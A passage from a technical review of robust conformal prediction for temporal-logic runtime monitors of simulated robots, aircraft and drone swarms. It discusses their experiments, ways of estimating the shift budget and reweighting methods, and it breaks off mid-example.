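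The direct method reached 80% coverage only with the shift correction. The state-level and predicate-level methods reached it without the correction, and the state-level method had the higher coverage of the two.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the network predicts the noise-free height exactly, so its errors are just the noise, and suppose only one of the five predicted steps determines the robustness. The following values come from this model, not from the paper.

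| Method | Threshold (feet) | Coverage in calibration | Coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, uncorrected | 2.5 | 80% | 76% |
| Direct, corrected | 4.7 | 94% | 91% |
| Predicate-level, uncorrected | 5.1 | 96% | 93% |
| State-level, uncorrected | 6.1 | 98% | 96% |

The direct method calibrates only the error that affects the formula's robustness. The predicate-level threshold must bound the largest of five errors, although four of them have no effect on the robustness. The state-level threshold also covers errors in the harmless direction. Both thresholds are therefore loose enough to maintain coverage under this shift without any correction. This slack cannot be relied on for other shifts, because it depends on the formula and the predictor, not on the size of the shift.

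In this model, the extra noise lowers coverage by only about 4 percentage points, but the direct method's correction has to allow for a drop of 14.2 points.

### A robot arm and a box moved by a centimetre

The second experiment in the 2023 paper uses a Franka robot arm in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator from NVIDIA. The arm picks up a 3-centimetre box, carries it past a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The formula requires that

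- the box comes within 0.2 metres of the target at some point,
- it comes within 0.9 metres of the inspector at some point, and
- whenever it is within 0.9 metres of the inspector, its speed is at most 0.6.

Both horizontal coordinates of the box's starting position are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 metres in calibration and between 0.41 and 0.61 metres in deployment. The predictor observes 400 steps and forecasts the next 516. The experiment used δ = 0.2 and K = 1,500, with 50 repetitions of 200 test runs each. The budget for the direct method was 0.051.

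The experiments with the state-level and predicate-level methods used only 25 of the 917 time steps, to limit the computing time of the state-level method. The predictor observed 11 steps and forecast 13, and the budget was 0.076. Both methods covered more than 80% of test runs. Their lower bounds were also higher than those of the older state-level method, which splits δ over the steps. For the direct method, coverage with and without the correction is shown only in a plot, without numerical values.

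Dropping time steps changes the requirement because the speed limit then applies only at the remaining steps, which are about 37 original steps apart. A short burst of speed between two of them does not count as a violation, so the bounds from these two methods are valid for the coarser formula but not the original.

Unusually, the engineer in this experiment could have calculated a budget without any deployment data. The two starting squares overlap in 90.25% of their area, so the total variation distance between the starting distributions is 0.0975. If the simulation is otherwise unchanged, the distance between the trajectory distributions is also 0.0975, and by the data processing inequality this bounds the shift in the distribution of every score. A budget of 0.0975 would put the direct threshold at the 1,348th smallest of the 1,500 scores, compared with the 1,278th for the estimated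 budget. A Kullback–Leibler budget would not work because some deployment starting positions never occur in calibration.

However, Zhao and colleagues kept only runs in which the box ended within 0.3 metres of the target. This removes failed grasps, which are among the failures a monitor is most needed to catch. It also makes the figure of 0.0975 approximate, since failures may be more common from some starting positions than from others. When monitoring a real run, we cannot know at step 400 whether it will end near the target, and so whether the guarantee applies. If 5% of all runs failed in this way, 80% coverage of the successful runs would ensure only 76% coverage overall.

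### Drone swarms at a slightly lower speed

Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on a swarm in SwarmLab, a drone simulator written in Matlab. The drones start at random positions and fly past 14 obstacles while keeping a constant distance from their neighbours. Their reference speed is 6 in calibration and 5.9 in deployment. The predictor, a recurrent network trained on 200 runs, takes the first 50 steps as input and forecasts the next 70.

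The STL formula concerns one drone in a swarm of five. The drone must always stay at a height of at least 10 and at least 18.75 from the centre of every obstacle, measured along whichever horizontal coordinate differs more. It must also eventually reach a forward position of 600. The experiment used δ = 0.2, K = 500 and ε = 0.172, with 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each. Coverage of the corrected direct method was centred above the 80% target, and the state-level and predicate-level methods also exceeded it.

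The change in speed is only 1.7%, but it uses up 86% of the largest budget that allows a finite bound at δ = 0.2. This is probably because the predictor learned from faster drones and overestimates how far the slower ones will get, by an amount that grows over the 70 steps. The shift between whole trajectories is probably much larger. If the starting positions are the only source of randomness, one can tell from a trajectory which reference speed produced it, so the total variation is 1. This experiment therefore depends entirely on a budget for the scores, unlike the robot arm experiment.

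A second set of experiments uses the spatial logic STREL, with swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones. An observer on the ground can communicate directly only with drones at heights of up to 50 metres, and one drone relays messages between the others. The formula also requires that drone 1 can always reach a drone at such a height within a communication time of 6, where the communication time between two drones is 0.2 times their distance. The budgets were 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 for the three swarm sizes. In the swarm of five, the uncorrected direct method fell short of 80%. The other two methods were again more conservative. The published proof does not fully cover these two methods when communication times depend on the drones' positions, as they do here. The experiments are therefore the main support for using them in this setting.

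The authors also measured computing times, in seconds:

| | 5 drones | 7 drones | 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on 500 runs, direct | 22.6 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Calibration on 500 runs, state-level | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Calibration on 500 runs, predicate-level | 11.4 | 16.0 | 22.9 |
| One test run, direct | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| One test run, state-level | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| One test run, predicate-level | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.186 |

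These times exclude trajectory prediction. Computing the normalisation constants takes up to 0.1 seconds more for the state-level method and 4.6 to 9.2 seconds more for the predicate-level method, but this happens only once, before deployment. The times for test runs include checking coverage, which a deployed monitor would not do. Even so, the state-level method looks too slow for a monitor that has to update several times per second, and its time per run grows faster than the number of drones.

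### What the budgets cost

The ranks and drops, all calculated from the rank formula, show how much each budget moves the threshold. The last column gives the resulting drop in the direct method's lower bound, in standard deviations of the score, if the scores were normally distributed. For the other two methods, it gives the increase in their normalised threshold.

| Experiment | δ | K | ε | Rank without correction | Rank with correction | Change for normal scores |
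|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.142 | 1,601 | 1,885 | 0.7 |
| Robot arm, direct | 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.051 | 1,201 | 1,278 | 0.2 |
| Robot arm, other methods | 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.076 | 1,201 | 1,315 | 0.3 |
| Drones, STL | 0.2 | 500 | 0.172 | 401 | 487 | 1.1 |
| 5 drones, STREL | 0.2 | 500 | 0.140 | 401 | 471 | 0.7 |
| 7 drones, STREL | 0.2 | 500 | 0.077 | 401 | 440 | 0.3 |
| 10 drones, STREL | 0.2 | 500 | 0.145 | 401 | 474 | 0.8 |
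| 5 drones, three predictors | 0.3 | 500 | 0.217 | 351 | 460 | 0.9 |

In the STL experiment with drones, the correction moves the threshold from the 100th largest score to the 14th largest. A monitor with an 80% target must then use a bound that 97.2% of simulated runs satisfy. The threshold rises quickly as ε nears its limit, because the largest scores are usually further apart than those in the middle. For normally distributed scores, increasing ε from 0.142 to 0.172 raises the threshold about as much as increasing it from zero to 0.08.

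Coverage alone does not show whether such a bound is useful. A monitor that always reports a very low bound has 100% coverage but never certifies a run. Zhao and colleagues plot the lower bounds next to the actual robustness for one repetition of each experiment, but they do not state how many runs each monitor would certify.

### Three predictors

The last row of the table compares the recurrent network with a convolutional network and a transformer as trajectory predictors in the swarm of five with the STREL formula. The common budget is the largest of the three shift estimates, 0.217. This budget would give no finite bound at δ = 0.2, and the experiment uses δ = 0.3, for a target of 70%. There was only one repetition, with 100 test runs.

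| Predictor | Prediction accuracy | Coverage, direct | Coverage, state-level and predicate-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | good | 78% | 100% |
| Convolutional | slightly better | 69% | 100% |
| Transformer | clearly worst | 87% | 100% |

Coverage in 100 out of 100 runs implies, with 95% confidence, a true coverage of at least 97%, so the state-level and predicate-level methods far exceed the 70% target. The shift correction explains only part of the gap, since it raises the level to 91.7%. The rest comes from bounding every predicate at every step, as in the F-16 model. Reporting how often all the states lay in their balls, or how often all the predicate bounds held, would have separated the two causes.

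The convolutional network's result of 69% is compatible with the target. If the true coverage were exactly 70%, 100 runs would include 69 or fewer covered runs almost half the time. But the 95% confidence interval is wide (59% to 78%), so the result is also compatible with a true coverage well below the target.

The budget may have been slightly too small for this predictor. Coverage dropped by about 23 points from the threshold's calibration level of 91.7%, slightly more than the whole budget. A drop this large fits within the budget only if nearly all of the shift moves scores across this threshold, which ordinary shifts do not do. If the lower speed added a constant to normally distributed scores, a total variation of 0.217 would reduce coverage to about 80%, and 69 or fewer covered runs out of 100 would then occur less than 1% of the time. So either the shift was close to the worst case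 or its true size exceeded 0.217, and one repetition with 100 runs is not enough to determine which.

The worst predictor had the highest direct coverage. This can happen because the same additional error lowers coverage more for an accurate predictor, whose scores lie close together, than for an inaccurate one. In the normal model, adding a constant that reduces the accurate predictor's coverage to 80% leaves a predictor with five times the spread at 90%. A better predictor gives tighter bounds, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared the transformer with the other two, but its coverage can be more sensitive to a shift.

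Lower average error also does not guarantee a smaller radius. At the last step, the recurrent network had a smaller state-level radius than the convolutional network, although its average errors were slightly larger. The paper attributes this to the normalisation constants, which depend on the largest errors in separate data.

### What the coverage figures test

For the arm and the swarm, the authors estimated the budget, the total variation between the score distributions, from the same pools of deployment runs that they then used for testing. If the density estimates are accurate, the corrected threshold must reach its target coverage on average. The experiments therefore check the implementation and show how conservative the methods are, but they do not test whether an engineer could have chosen an adequate budget in advance.

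The repetitions for the robot arm and the drone also add less evidence than independent repetitions would, because they reuse runs. The F-16 experiment used new runs each time, 5,000 test runs in total. For the robot arm, each of the 50 repetitions draws its 200 test runs from the same 934. Any two calibration samples of 1,500 share at least 1,266 runs, because only 1,734 are available after training. The drone experiments have a pool of 500 test runs. At 80% coverage, 500 independent runs give a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which resampling cannot reduce.

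### Reachable sets with larger shifts

Hashemi and colleagues first fixed the budget, then built a shifted system just within it. They tested their method for reachable sets on a hovering quadcopter with 12 state variables, controlled by a neural network, and on the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, an unstable system with two state variables. In both, the shift adds random noise. They used K = 10,000 calibration runs and estimated the actual total variation from 300,000 runs of each kind.

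The table compares two kinds of coverage. Score coverage is the share of deployed runs whose score is at most the threshold, and set coverage is the share of runs that stay inside the final set at every step.

| | Quadcopter, noise variance × 1.8 | Quadcopter, noise variance × 2.2 | Van der Pol, noise variance × 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Budget ε | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
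| Estimated total variation | 0.1445 | 0.2395 | 0.2085 |
| Level used after correction | 95% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Score coverage, uncorrected | 70.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| Score coverage, corrected | 88.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Set coverage, uncorrected | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Set coverage, corrected | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |

These results are the clearest evidence that the correction can be necessary. Without it, score coverage fell 9 to 21 percentage points short of the target, and with test samples of 300,000 runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall.

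The experiments also show why total variation is conservative. For the Van der Pol system, the total variation budget allows for a coverage loss of 22.5 points at every threshold. The uncorrected threshold, which has a level of 77% in the simulator, lost about 21 points under the shift, roughly the entire budget. The corrected threshold, which has a level of 99.5%, lost only 3.6 points. More noise moves much of the probability out of the middle of the score distribution, so a threshold far above the middle loses little coverage.

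For the quadcopter, the final set contained all 10,000 test runs with or without the correction. Its surrogate set consists of 64 pieces from a fast method that overestimates the range of the neural network's outputs, and this overestimate hides the effect of the shift. The Van der Pol runs start in a square with sides of 0.005, and an exact computation with a single piece was feasible. The final set for this system covers almost the same share of runs as the score threshold. The widths of the sets appear only in plots, without numbers, so it is hard to compare how much the correction enlarges the sets in the two systems.

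Training the surrogate took most of the computing time, 112 minutes for the quadcopter and 27 minutes for the oscillator. Computing the surrogate set took 149 seconds for the quadcopter and 0.14 seconds for the oscillator, and the conformal step took half a second or less.

### Conformal monitoring inside a learned controller

In the experiments so far, the monitor only observes, but *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal bounds to change a controller's actions. The controller is a neural network that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a commanded airspeed. It is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The formula requires the airspeed to stay within a given percentage of the command during the last seconds of a 60-second run.

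At each 0.1-second step, a linear model predicts the next airspeed for every throttle setting within reach. The controller adds a conformal interval around the prediction, computes the worst-case robustness over the next six steps and chooses a setting that keeps it positive, if there is one. The experiment compares this method, called a shield, with the unshielded network and with a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle can change. Each entry below is the share of 20 runs that satisfied the formula.

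| Disturbance | Requirement | No shield | Rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | within 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | within 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | within 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | within 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong disturbance combines a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, noise, delay and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The conformal shield had 19 successful runs, compared with 12 without a shield and 15 with the rate limit. Its advantage over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 in Fisher's exact test), but its advantage over the rate limit could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The shield also slowed the response. When the commanded speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second without disturbances, the airspeed took 6.3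 seconds to settle with the conformal shield, compared with 2.3 without a shield and 4.7 with the rate limit.

Beirami and Islam's method does not support the strong probabilistic guarantee they claim under distribution shift. They calibrated the interval under nominal conditions. Widening it for a shift is optional in their algorithm, and they report no shift budget. Even without a shift, each interval has a failure probability of 0.3. Adding this up over six steps gives a bound of 1.8, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. The shield also changes the throttle settings, so the runs it produces differ from the ones used for calibration. The experiment shows that conformal bounds can be useful in a controller, but it does not test robust conformal prediction. It also does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the formula becomes stricter as the disturbances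 grow.

### Tests on physical systems

A non-exhaustive search of arXiv in December 2026 found no test of the f-divergence methods for STL on physical hardware. In all the experiments above, the calibration and deployment runs are simulated. The changes between calibration and deployment are also simple: more noise, a box moved by a centimetre, or a speed reduced by 1.7%. Real systems can differ from their simulators in many ways at once.

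The closest evidence from real data comes from spacecraft pose estimation, in which a neural network computes a spacecraft's position and orientation from an image. Engineers have to calibrate on synthetic images because only those have reliable labels. According to *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026), the network makes larger errors on real images, so a threshold computed from synthetic ones is too small. This failure is hard to notice because the prediction regions still have a plausible size and shape.

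*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) measures the size of this effect for several networks. The regions were computed from 1,000 synthetic images with a target coverage of 90%. They were about the right size for new synthetic images, but would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to restore 90% coverage on real images. Some of the networks with low factors had regions that were already too wide to be informative.

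Factors of this size would be a problem for a total variation budget. With a target of 90% and normally distributed errors in one dimension, a factor above about 1.3 means the original region covers less than 80% of real cases. The total variation is then above 0.1, so no amount of calibration data gives a finite bound.

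## How the shift budget is chosen and estimated

The robust theorems guarantee coverage if the shift is at most ε, which the engineer has to supply. Long and colleagues name three ways to choose ε: using prior knowledge, using additional validation data, or treating it as a free parameter that trades validity against conservatism. Estimating ε from data in the STL experiments with the robot arm and the drones required hundreds of runs of the deployed system.

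### Kernel estimates from runs of both systems

Zhao and colleagues (2023) estimate the total variation between score distributions in four steps:

1. Draw runs at random from D0 and from D: 1,000 of each for the F-16 and 800 of each for the robot arm.
2. Compute the direct, state-level and predicate-level score of every run.
3. For each kind of score, fit a density to each of the two samples with a Gaussian kernel estimator, which places a small normal curve on every data point and averages the curves.
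4. Integrate half the absolute difference between the two densities, and take the largest of the three results as ε.

The drone experiments use the same procedure with 800 calibration runs and 500 deployment runs. Taking the largest estimate gives one budget for all three methods, but makes two of them more conservative than their own estimates require.

According to the paper, the estimate serves only to validate its algorithms, and in practice ε can be a tuning parameter, as is common in robust control, where engineers design a controller to tolerate a chosen amount of model error. Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison.

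The shift budget ε is only partly comparable to the model error in robust control, which often has a physical meaning, such as a tolerance on a mass or a delay, that an engineer can look up or measure. A total variation of 0.142 between two score distributions has no such meaning. Under total variation, the rank of the threshold also depends only on 1 − δ + ε, so δ = 0.2 with ε = 0.1 gives the same threshold as δ = 0.1 with no assumed shift. An engineer who tunes ε without evidence about the shift is therefore only setting a higher coverage level in the simulator.

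### Shift in trajectories and shift in scores

Zhao and colleagues assume that the divergence between the trajectory distributions D and D0 is at most ε, but they estimate the divergence between distributions of scores. In the F-16 example, where the standard deviation of the height noise rises from 3 to 3.5 feet, the trajectory divergence exceeds ε, so the assumption is false.

In the earlier calculation from the noise model, the calibration and deployment distributions of whole trajectories were 2.8 nats apart, with a total variation distance of about 0.74. They differ most in the probability that the root-mean-square deviation from the recorded flight exceeds 3.23 feet, which happens in about 86% of deployment runs but only 12% of calibration runs. The noise level is hard to infer from a single height but can usually be inferred from all 106 together.

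The score-level shift is much smaller and depends on the score. The values in the next table are calculated, not taken from the paper. Like the earlier model of this experiment, the calculation assumes that the network predicts the noise-free heights exactly, the normalisation constants are equal, and one predicted step determines the robustness.

| What is compared | Total variation |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 0.737 |
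| State-level scores | 0.171 |
| Predicate-level scores | 0.117 |
| Direct scores | 0.074 |

The published estimate of 0.142 is within the range of the three scores. A real network also makes its own errors, which are similar in both distributions and reduce the effect of the extra noise, so the largest of the three could plausibly have been below 0.171.

The trajectory-level assumption therefore fails at ε = 0.142, but the conclusion is still valid if the score-level bound holds. Zhao and colleagues use the assumption only to derive that bound from the data processing inequality. Cauchois and colleagues state their coverage guarantee directly for sets of score distributions.

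A score-level budget, however, applies to only one score. It no longer applies if the engineer retrains the predictor, changes the observation time or, in the direct method, rewrites the formula. A trajectory-level budget would still apply after all these changes. The state-level score is a useful compromise because one budget for it applies to every formula over the same steps.

### Errors in the density estimate

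Total variation estimated from smoothed densities can be too low or too high. Smoothing two distributions with the same kernel is equivalent to adding the same independent noise to both, which can reduce the total variation between them but never increase it. Random variation in the samples tends to raise the estimate. Even without any shift, two samples of 800 scores from one normal distribution would give an estimated total variation of about 0.04 with a common default bandwidth. The robot arm's budget of 0.051 is barely above this value, so the estimate alone is weak evidence that its scores shifted.

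More data reduces both errors when the densities are smooth, but no sample size makes the estimate a guaranteed upper limit. Suppose a billion values are drawn at random from a continuous calibration distribution, and the deployed scores can take only those values. The total variation is 1, because the calibration distribution gives those values no probability. Yet a sample of 500 deployment scores would look exactly like a calibration sample, since it would almost never contain the same value twice. A useful upper limit on total variation therefore requires an assumption about how smooth the distributions are.

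The shift in this example is also harmless, because the billion values are spread in the same way as the calibration scores, so every threshold has almost the same coverage under both distributions. Total variation includes differences that don't affect a threshold's coverage, and these differences make total variation impossible to bound from samples.

### A gap that samples can bound

Coverage depends only on the probability that a score is at most the threshold. Let F₀ and F be the distribution functions of the calibration and deployment scores, and define the one-sided gap as

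γ = max over c of (F₀(c) − F(c)).

For every threshold C̃, coverage in deployment is F(C̃) ≥ F₀(C̃) − γ. The rest of the proof for total variation carries over with γ in place of ε, so the rank

p = ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + γ)⌉

ensures coverage of at least 1 − δ. The proof in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* passes through a similar difference in probability at the threshold before replacing it with the total variation.

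The gap is never larger than the total variation, because "the score is at most c" is one of the events that total variation covers. It can be much smaller. If deployment only lowers the scores, γ is zero, whatever the total variation. In the F-16 model, more noise makes both very low and very high direct scores more common, but only the high ones add to the gap, so the gap is 0.037, half the total variation. For the state-level score, the extra noise only raises the scores, so the gap equals the total variation of 0.171.

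The maximum can also leave out thresholds the engineer would never use. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 3, deployment B has a gap of 0.15 at c = 0 but none at c = 1 or above. If the engineer decides in advance never to use a threshold below 1, the budget for deployment B is zero.

Unlike total variation, the gap has an upper limit that samples can establish without assumptions about the densities. Let F_m be the share of m independent deployment scores that are at most c. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which also underlies the simple recipe for calibration-conditional guarantees, F is at least

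F_m(c) − √(ln(1/β)/(2m))

at every c at once, with confidence 1 − β. For 500 deployment runs and 95% confidence, the error term is 0.055. This also holds for distributions that put positive probability on single values. Direct scores often have such a distribution, because the score is exactly zero whenever an already observed step determines both the predicted and the actual robustness.

The engineer does not know F₀ exactly either, so the simulated sample adds an error term of the same form. With 1,000 runs from each system and the 5% risk split equally between them, each term is 0.043. If the observed gap in the F-16 example were as large as the estimated total variation of 0.142, the certified budget would be 0.228, which is above δ = 0.2 and gives no finite bound. Increasing the number of simulated runs to 100,000 would lower the budget to 0.189 and make the bound finite. Engineers can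 usually run that many simulations, so the main constraint is the number of deployment runs.

These simulated runs should be separate from the calibration sample. Otherwise the budget depends on the calibration scores, and the proof of the rank formula no longer applies. The probability that the budget is too small, at most 0.05, must be added to δ, so a new run violates its bound with probability at most δ + 0.05.

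### Why not calibrate on the deployment runs?

An engineer with enough deployment runs to estimate ε can use those runs to calibrate an ordinary conformal bound. That bound needs no shift budget, and its validity does not depend on the simulator. Four runs are enough for a finite bound at δ = 0.2.

The objection applies fully to the published experiments. For the drones, Zhao and colleagues obtained ε = 0.172 from 500 deployment runs, which made their robust threshold the 487th smallest of 500 simulated scores. The 401st smallest of the 500 deployment scores would have been a valid threshold for new runs, with coverage between 80% and 80.2% for continuous scores. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 deployed runs for each check of their budget. The experiments are still sound as tests of the theory, but they do not show a situation in which an engineer would want the method.

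Four runs give only a marginal guarantee. The coverage of the largest of four scores falls below 80% in 41% of samples and below 50% in 6%. Estimating a budget does not solve this problem, because it needs more deployment runs than careful ordinary calibration does. The next table compares the minimum number of deployment runs each needs for a finite bound at δ = 0.2.

| Use of the deployment runs | Minimum number of runs |
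|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal bound, marginal guarantee | 4 |
| Ordinary conformal bound, 95% confidence | 14 |
| Certified one-sided gap, 95% confidence | 38 |

The second row follows from 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, the probability that 14 scores all fall below the 80% quantile. The last row is the best case, with no shift and unlimited simulated data. Even then, the error term alone must be below 0.2.

A short argument extends the comparison to any number of runs. Let e be the error term for the deployment sample. A certified budget ε̂ is at least F₀(c) − F_m(c) + e at every c. The robust threshold satisfies F₀(C̃) ≥ 1 − δ + ε̂, apart from calibration error, and therefore

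F_m(C̃) ≥ F₀(C̃) − ε̂ + e ≥ 1 − δ + e.

But any threshold with F_m(C̃) ≥ 1 − δ + e is already valid by the simple recipe applied to the deployment scores alone. The simulator's contribution cancels out, so at the same confidence, a budget certified from deployment runs can never give a lower threshold than those runs give alone.

A shift budget is useful only when the engineer has no deployment runs for the system and conditions in question, or has information about the shift from sources other than complete runs.

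### Budgets from variation within the calibration data

Cauchois and colleagues estimate the shift budget without deployment data. They assume that future data may differ from the calibration data as much as parts of the calibration data differ from the whole. For STL, the parts could be simulated runs with similar settings, such as wind speed, payload or starting position.

The engineer first chooses κ, the minimum share of the runs that a part must contain. The algorithm describes each run by a vector of features and draws k random directions in feature space. Along each direction, it considers every slab (the runs whose features lie between two parallel planes) that contains at least a share κ of the runs. For a given threshold q, it finds the slab with the lowest coverage in each direction. It then chooses the smallest q for which this worst coverage reaches 1 − δ in most directions,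 say 95% of them. Finally, it converts q into a budget, the largest ε for which the robust threshold does not exceed q. For total variation, this budget is the share of all calibration scores up to q, minus 1 − δ, apart from the finite-sample correction.

Suppose the scores are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 feet in the windiest third of simulated flights and 2 feet in the others. If δ = 0.2, κ = 1/3, and wind is the only feature, then q is 3.4 feet, because this threshold covers 80% of the windiest flights. This threshold covers 90% of all flights, so the total variation budget is 0.10 and the corresponding Kullback–Leibler budget is 0.047 nats.

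The budget ε is much smaller than the distance to the worst part of the data. If every deployment flight had wind like that of the windiest third, the total variation distance between calibration and deployment would be 0.67 for the conditions and 0.22 for the scores. Setting ε to either value would rule out a finite bound, but the threshold of 3.4 feet still covers 80% of those flights. The method chooses ε to give enough coverage on particular parts of the data, so ε is not an upper bound on how much those parts differ from the whole.

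A second version uses a single direction instead of the random ones. It regresses the scores on the features in one half of the data to find the direction in which scores rise fastest, then uses the other half to find q along that direction. This version is faster and suits cases in which the engineer expects one dominant cause of large errors.

The method guarantees less than the word "budget" suggests. For the version with random directions, Cauchois and colleagues prove that the threshold has nearly the target coverage on every slab with a share of slightly more than κ, for nearly the intended proportion of directions, with high probability over the calibration sample. The shortfall in coverage shrinks roughly like 1/√(κn) for n runs and grows with the number of features. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it gives no numerical bound for a particular sample. For the version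 with one direction, they prove that coverage on all large parts approaches the target as the sample grows, but only if the same direction is worst for every threshold and the regression finds it. The robust theorem then adds protection against any other shift within the resulting ε.

Neither result implies that the deployed system will stay within ε. Cauchois and colleagues call finding the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question of their work.

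Their evidence comes from new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The creators of the new sets had followed the original collection process. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. Budgets from random directions, regression and a similar classification method all raised coverage without making the prediction sets much larger. This is encouraging because nobody designed these shifts to match the method's assumptions.

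The shift from a simulator to reality is harder to estimate. Variation between simulated runs can indicate what happens when the wind is stronger than usual, but it does not reveal an error that all the runs share. If the simulator gives the aircraft the wrong mass or leaves out a delay in the controls, every slab has the same error. The method therefore suits changes in how often simulated conditions occur, and the engineer has to account separately for errors in the simulator.

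### Budgets from other sites

A company with deployment data from some sites may want to start at a new one. If the sites are exchangeable, it can treat each site's shift as one data point and apply conformal prediction to the shifts. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves this kind of guarantee for the radius of a Wasserstein ball, across exchangeable problem instances such as independently sampled tasks.

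For the one-sided gap, the largest value among nine earlier sites is at least as large as the value at a tenth site with probability 90%. If the engineer uses this largest gap as the budget and sets δ = 0.1, a run at the new site violates its bound with probability at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The gaps at the earlier sites are estimates, but the paper also covers conservative substitutes for quantities that cannot be observed exactly, and the upper limits from the previous calculation could be used this way.

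A milder form of the circularity objection applies here, because the company could carry over the thresholds from the nine sites instead of the gaps. The gap is the better choice if each site has its own simulator, because thresholds can differ greatly between sites even when the simulators are about equally faithful. For example, one warehouse may have long routes and large prediction errors while another has short routes and small ones.

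Exchangeability is a strong requirement. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* warns that grouping a time series by successive periods does not make the groups exchangeable. The same applies to successive versions of a robot, or to sites that a company opens in order of difficulty.

*When Environments Shift* uses a simpler method for new conditions, such as an unfamiliar traffic density. It pools data from the most similar known conditions and estimates the shift as if the pooled data came from the new condition. This is reasonable when behaviour changes smoothly with the condition, but the resulting budget is an interpolation and is not guaranteed to be large enough. The engineer must also be able to measure the condition.

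### Budgets from known causes

Sometimes the cause of a shift is known and its size can be calculated. For the robot arm, the overlap of the two starting squares gave an approximate total variation budget of 0.0975 for any score, without any deployment runs.

One way to estimate the budget is to add up the probabilities of rare events that the simulator omits. Suppose it omits sensor faults, which affect at most 2% of deployed runs according to the manufacturer, and gusts above a certain speed, which affect at most 3% according to weather records. If the simulator is otherwise correct, we can pair each deployed run with a simulated run that is identical unless one of these events occurs. The two runs differ with probability at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, whether or not the events are independent, so ε = 0.05 is a valid trajectory-level budget for every formula and predictor.

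If an error such as a wrong mass also affects every run slightly, the engineer can use a Lévy–Prokhorov budget. The radius r then comes from a bound on the displacement, such as a known limit on the tracking error, and ε accounts for the rare events.

These are the most convincing budgets because someone can check each part separately. Their weak point is the assumption "otherwise correct", because the calculation covers only the causes the engineer thought of.

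### The largest shift that a certificate tolerates

An engineer who cannot justify a particular ε can instead report how large the shift could be before the guarantee fails. Hashemi and colleagues did this with one reachable set for the quadcopter, which they calibrated at 95%. They then calculated its guaranteed coverage as 95% − ε for each of their two budgets.

To certify a system before deployment, an engineer can calculate the largest tolerable shift from the number of simulated violations. The next table assumes 2,000 simulated runs and a maximum failure rate of 10% in deployment. Its values come from the worst-case formulas, not from a paper. The second column gives the exact 95% upper limit for the violation rate in the simulator. Because that limit already accounts for the random draw of the calibration runs, the engineer may calculate the tolerable shift after seeing the results.

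| Violations in 2,000 runs | Upper limit in the simulator | Largest total variation | Largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.099 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 2.6% | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 5.9% | 0.041 | 0.013 |

The total variation column is 10% minus the second column, so it adds no new information, but it is easy to compare with known causes of shift. For example, a system with 40 violations could tolerate the 5% of unmodelled faults and gusts from the previous example, but one with 100 violations could not. The Kullback–Leibler column separates the systems more clearly, since a system that never fails in simulation can tolerate 25 times as large a divergence as one with 100 violations.

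A runtime monitor can report a similar margin for each run. If the predicted robustness exceeds N of the K calibration scores, the direct method certifies the run for every total variation budget up to N/(K+1) − (1 − δ). With δ = 0.2, K = 2,000 and N = 1,950, the margin is 0.17. The margin helps rank runs by how fragile their certificates are, but it is not a guarantee for the individual run because it depends on both the calibration sample and the prediction.

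## Methods that use information from deployment

A shift budget has to allow for the worst distribution within its limit, even when the engineer knows a good deal about the deployment conditions. Complete deployment runs would make the budget unnecessary, but they may not exist yet. Often the engineer has partial information, such as weather records, an estimate of traffic density, runs under an earlier controller or the outcomes of past missions. The following methods use this information to correct for part of the shift, and some add a budget for the rest.

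| Approach | Information from deployment | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | inputs of deployment runs, without outcomes | prediction sets, including labels from learned STL formulas |
| Reweighting with a budget | the same inputs, and a limit on the remaining shift | prediction sets |
| Generated calibration data | an observable condition such as traffic density | collision avoidance |
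| Iterative replanning | runs under the current policy | collision avoidance |
| Online adjustment | the outcome of each run or prediction | prediction sets |

Only one paper on these methods deals with STL formulas, and it uses them as classifiers, not as requirements.

### Reweighting the calibration runs

Suppose that a third of simulated flights are windy but two thirds of deployed flights are, and that a windy flight behaves the same in both. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of the inputs X (here the wind) changes, while the distribution of the outcome Y for a given X does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by giving each calibration run the weight

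w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

A windy run has weight 2 and a calm run 0.5. Take the nine calibration scores from the first conformal example, and let three of the runs be windy:

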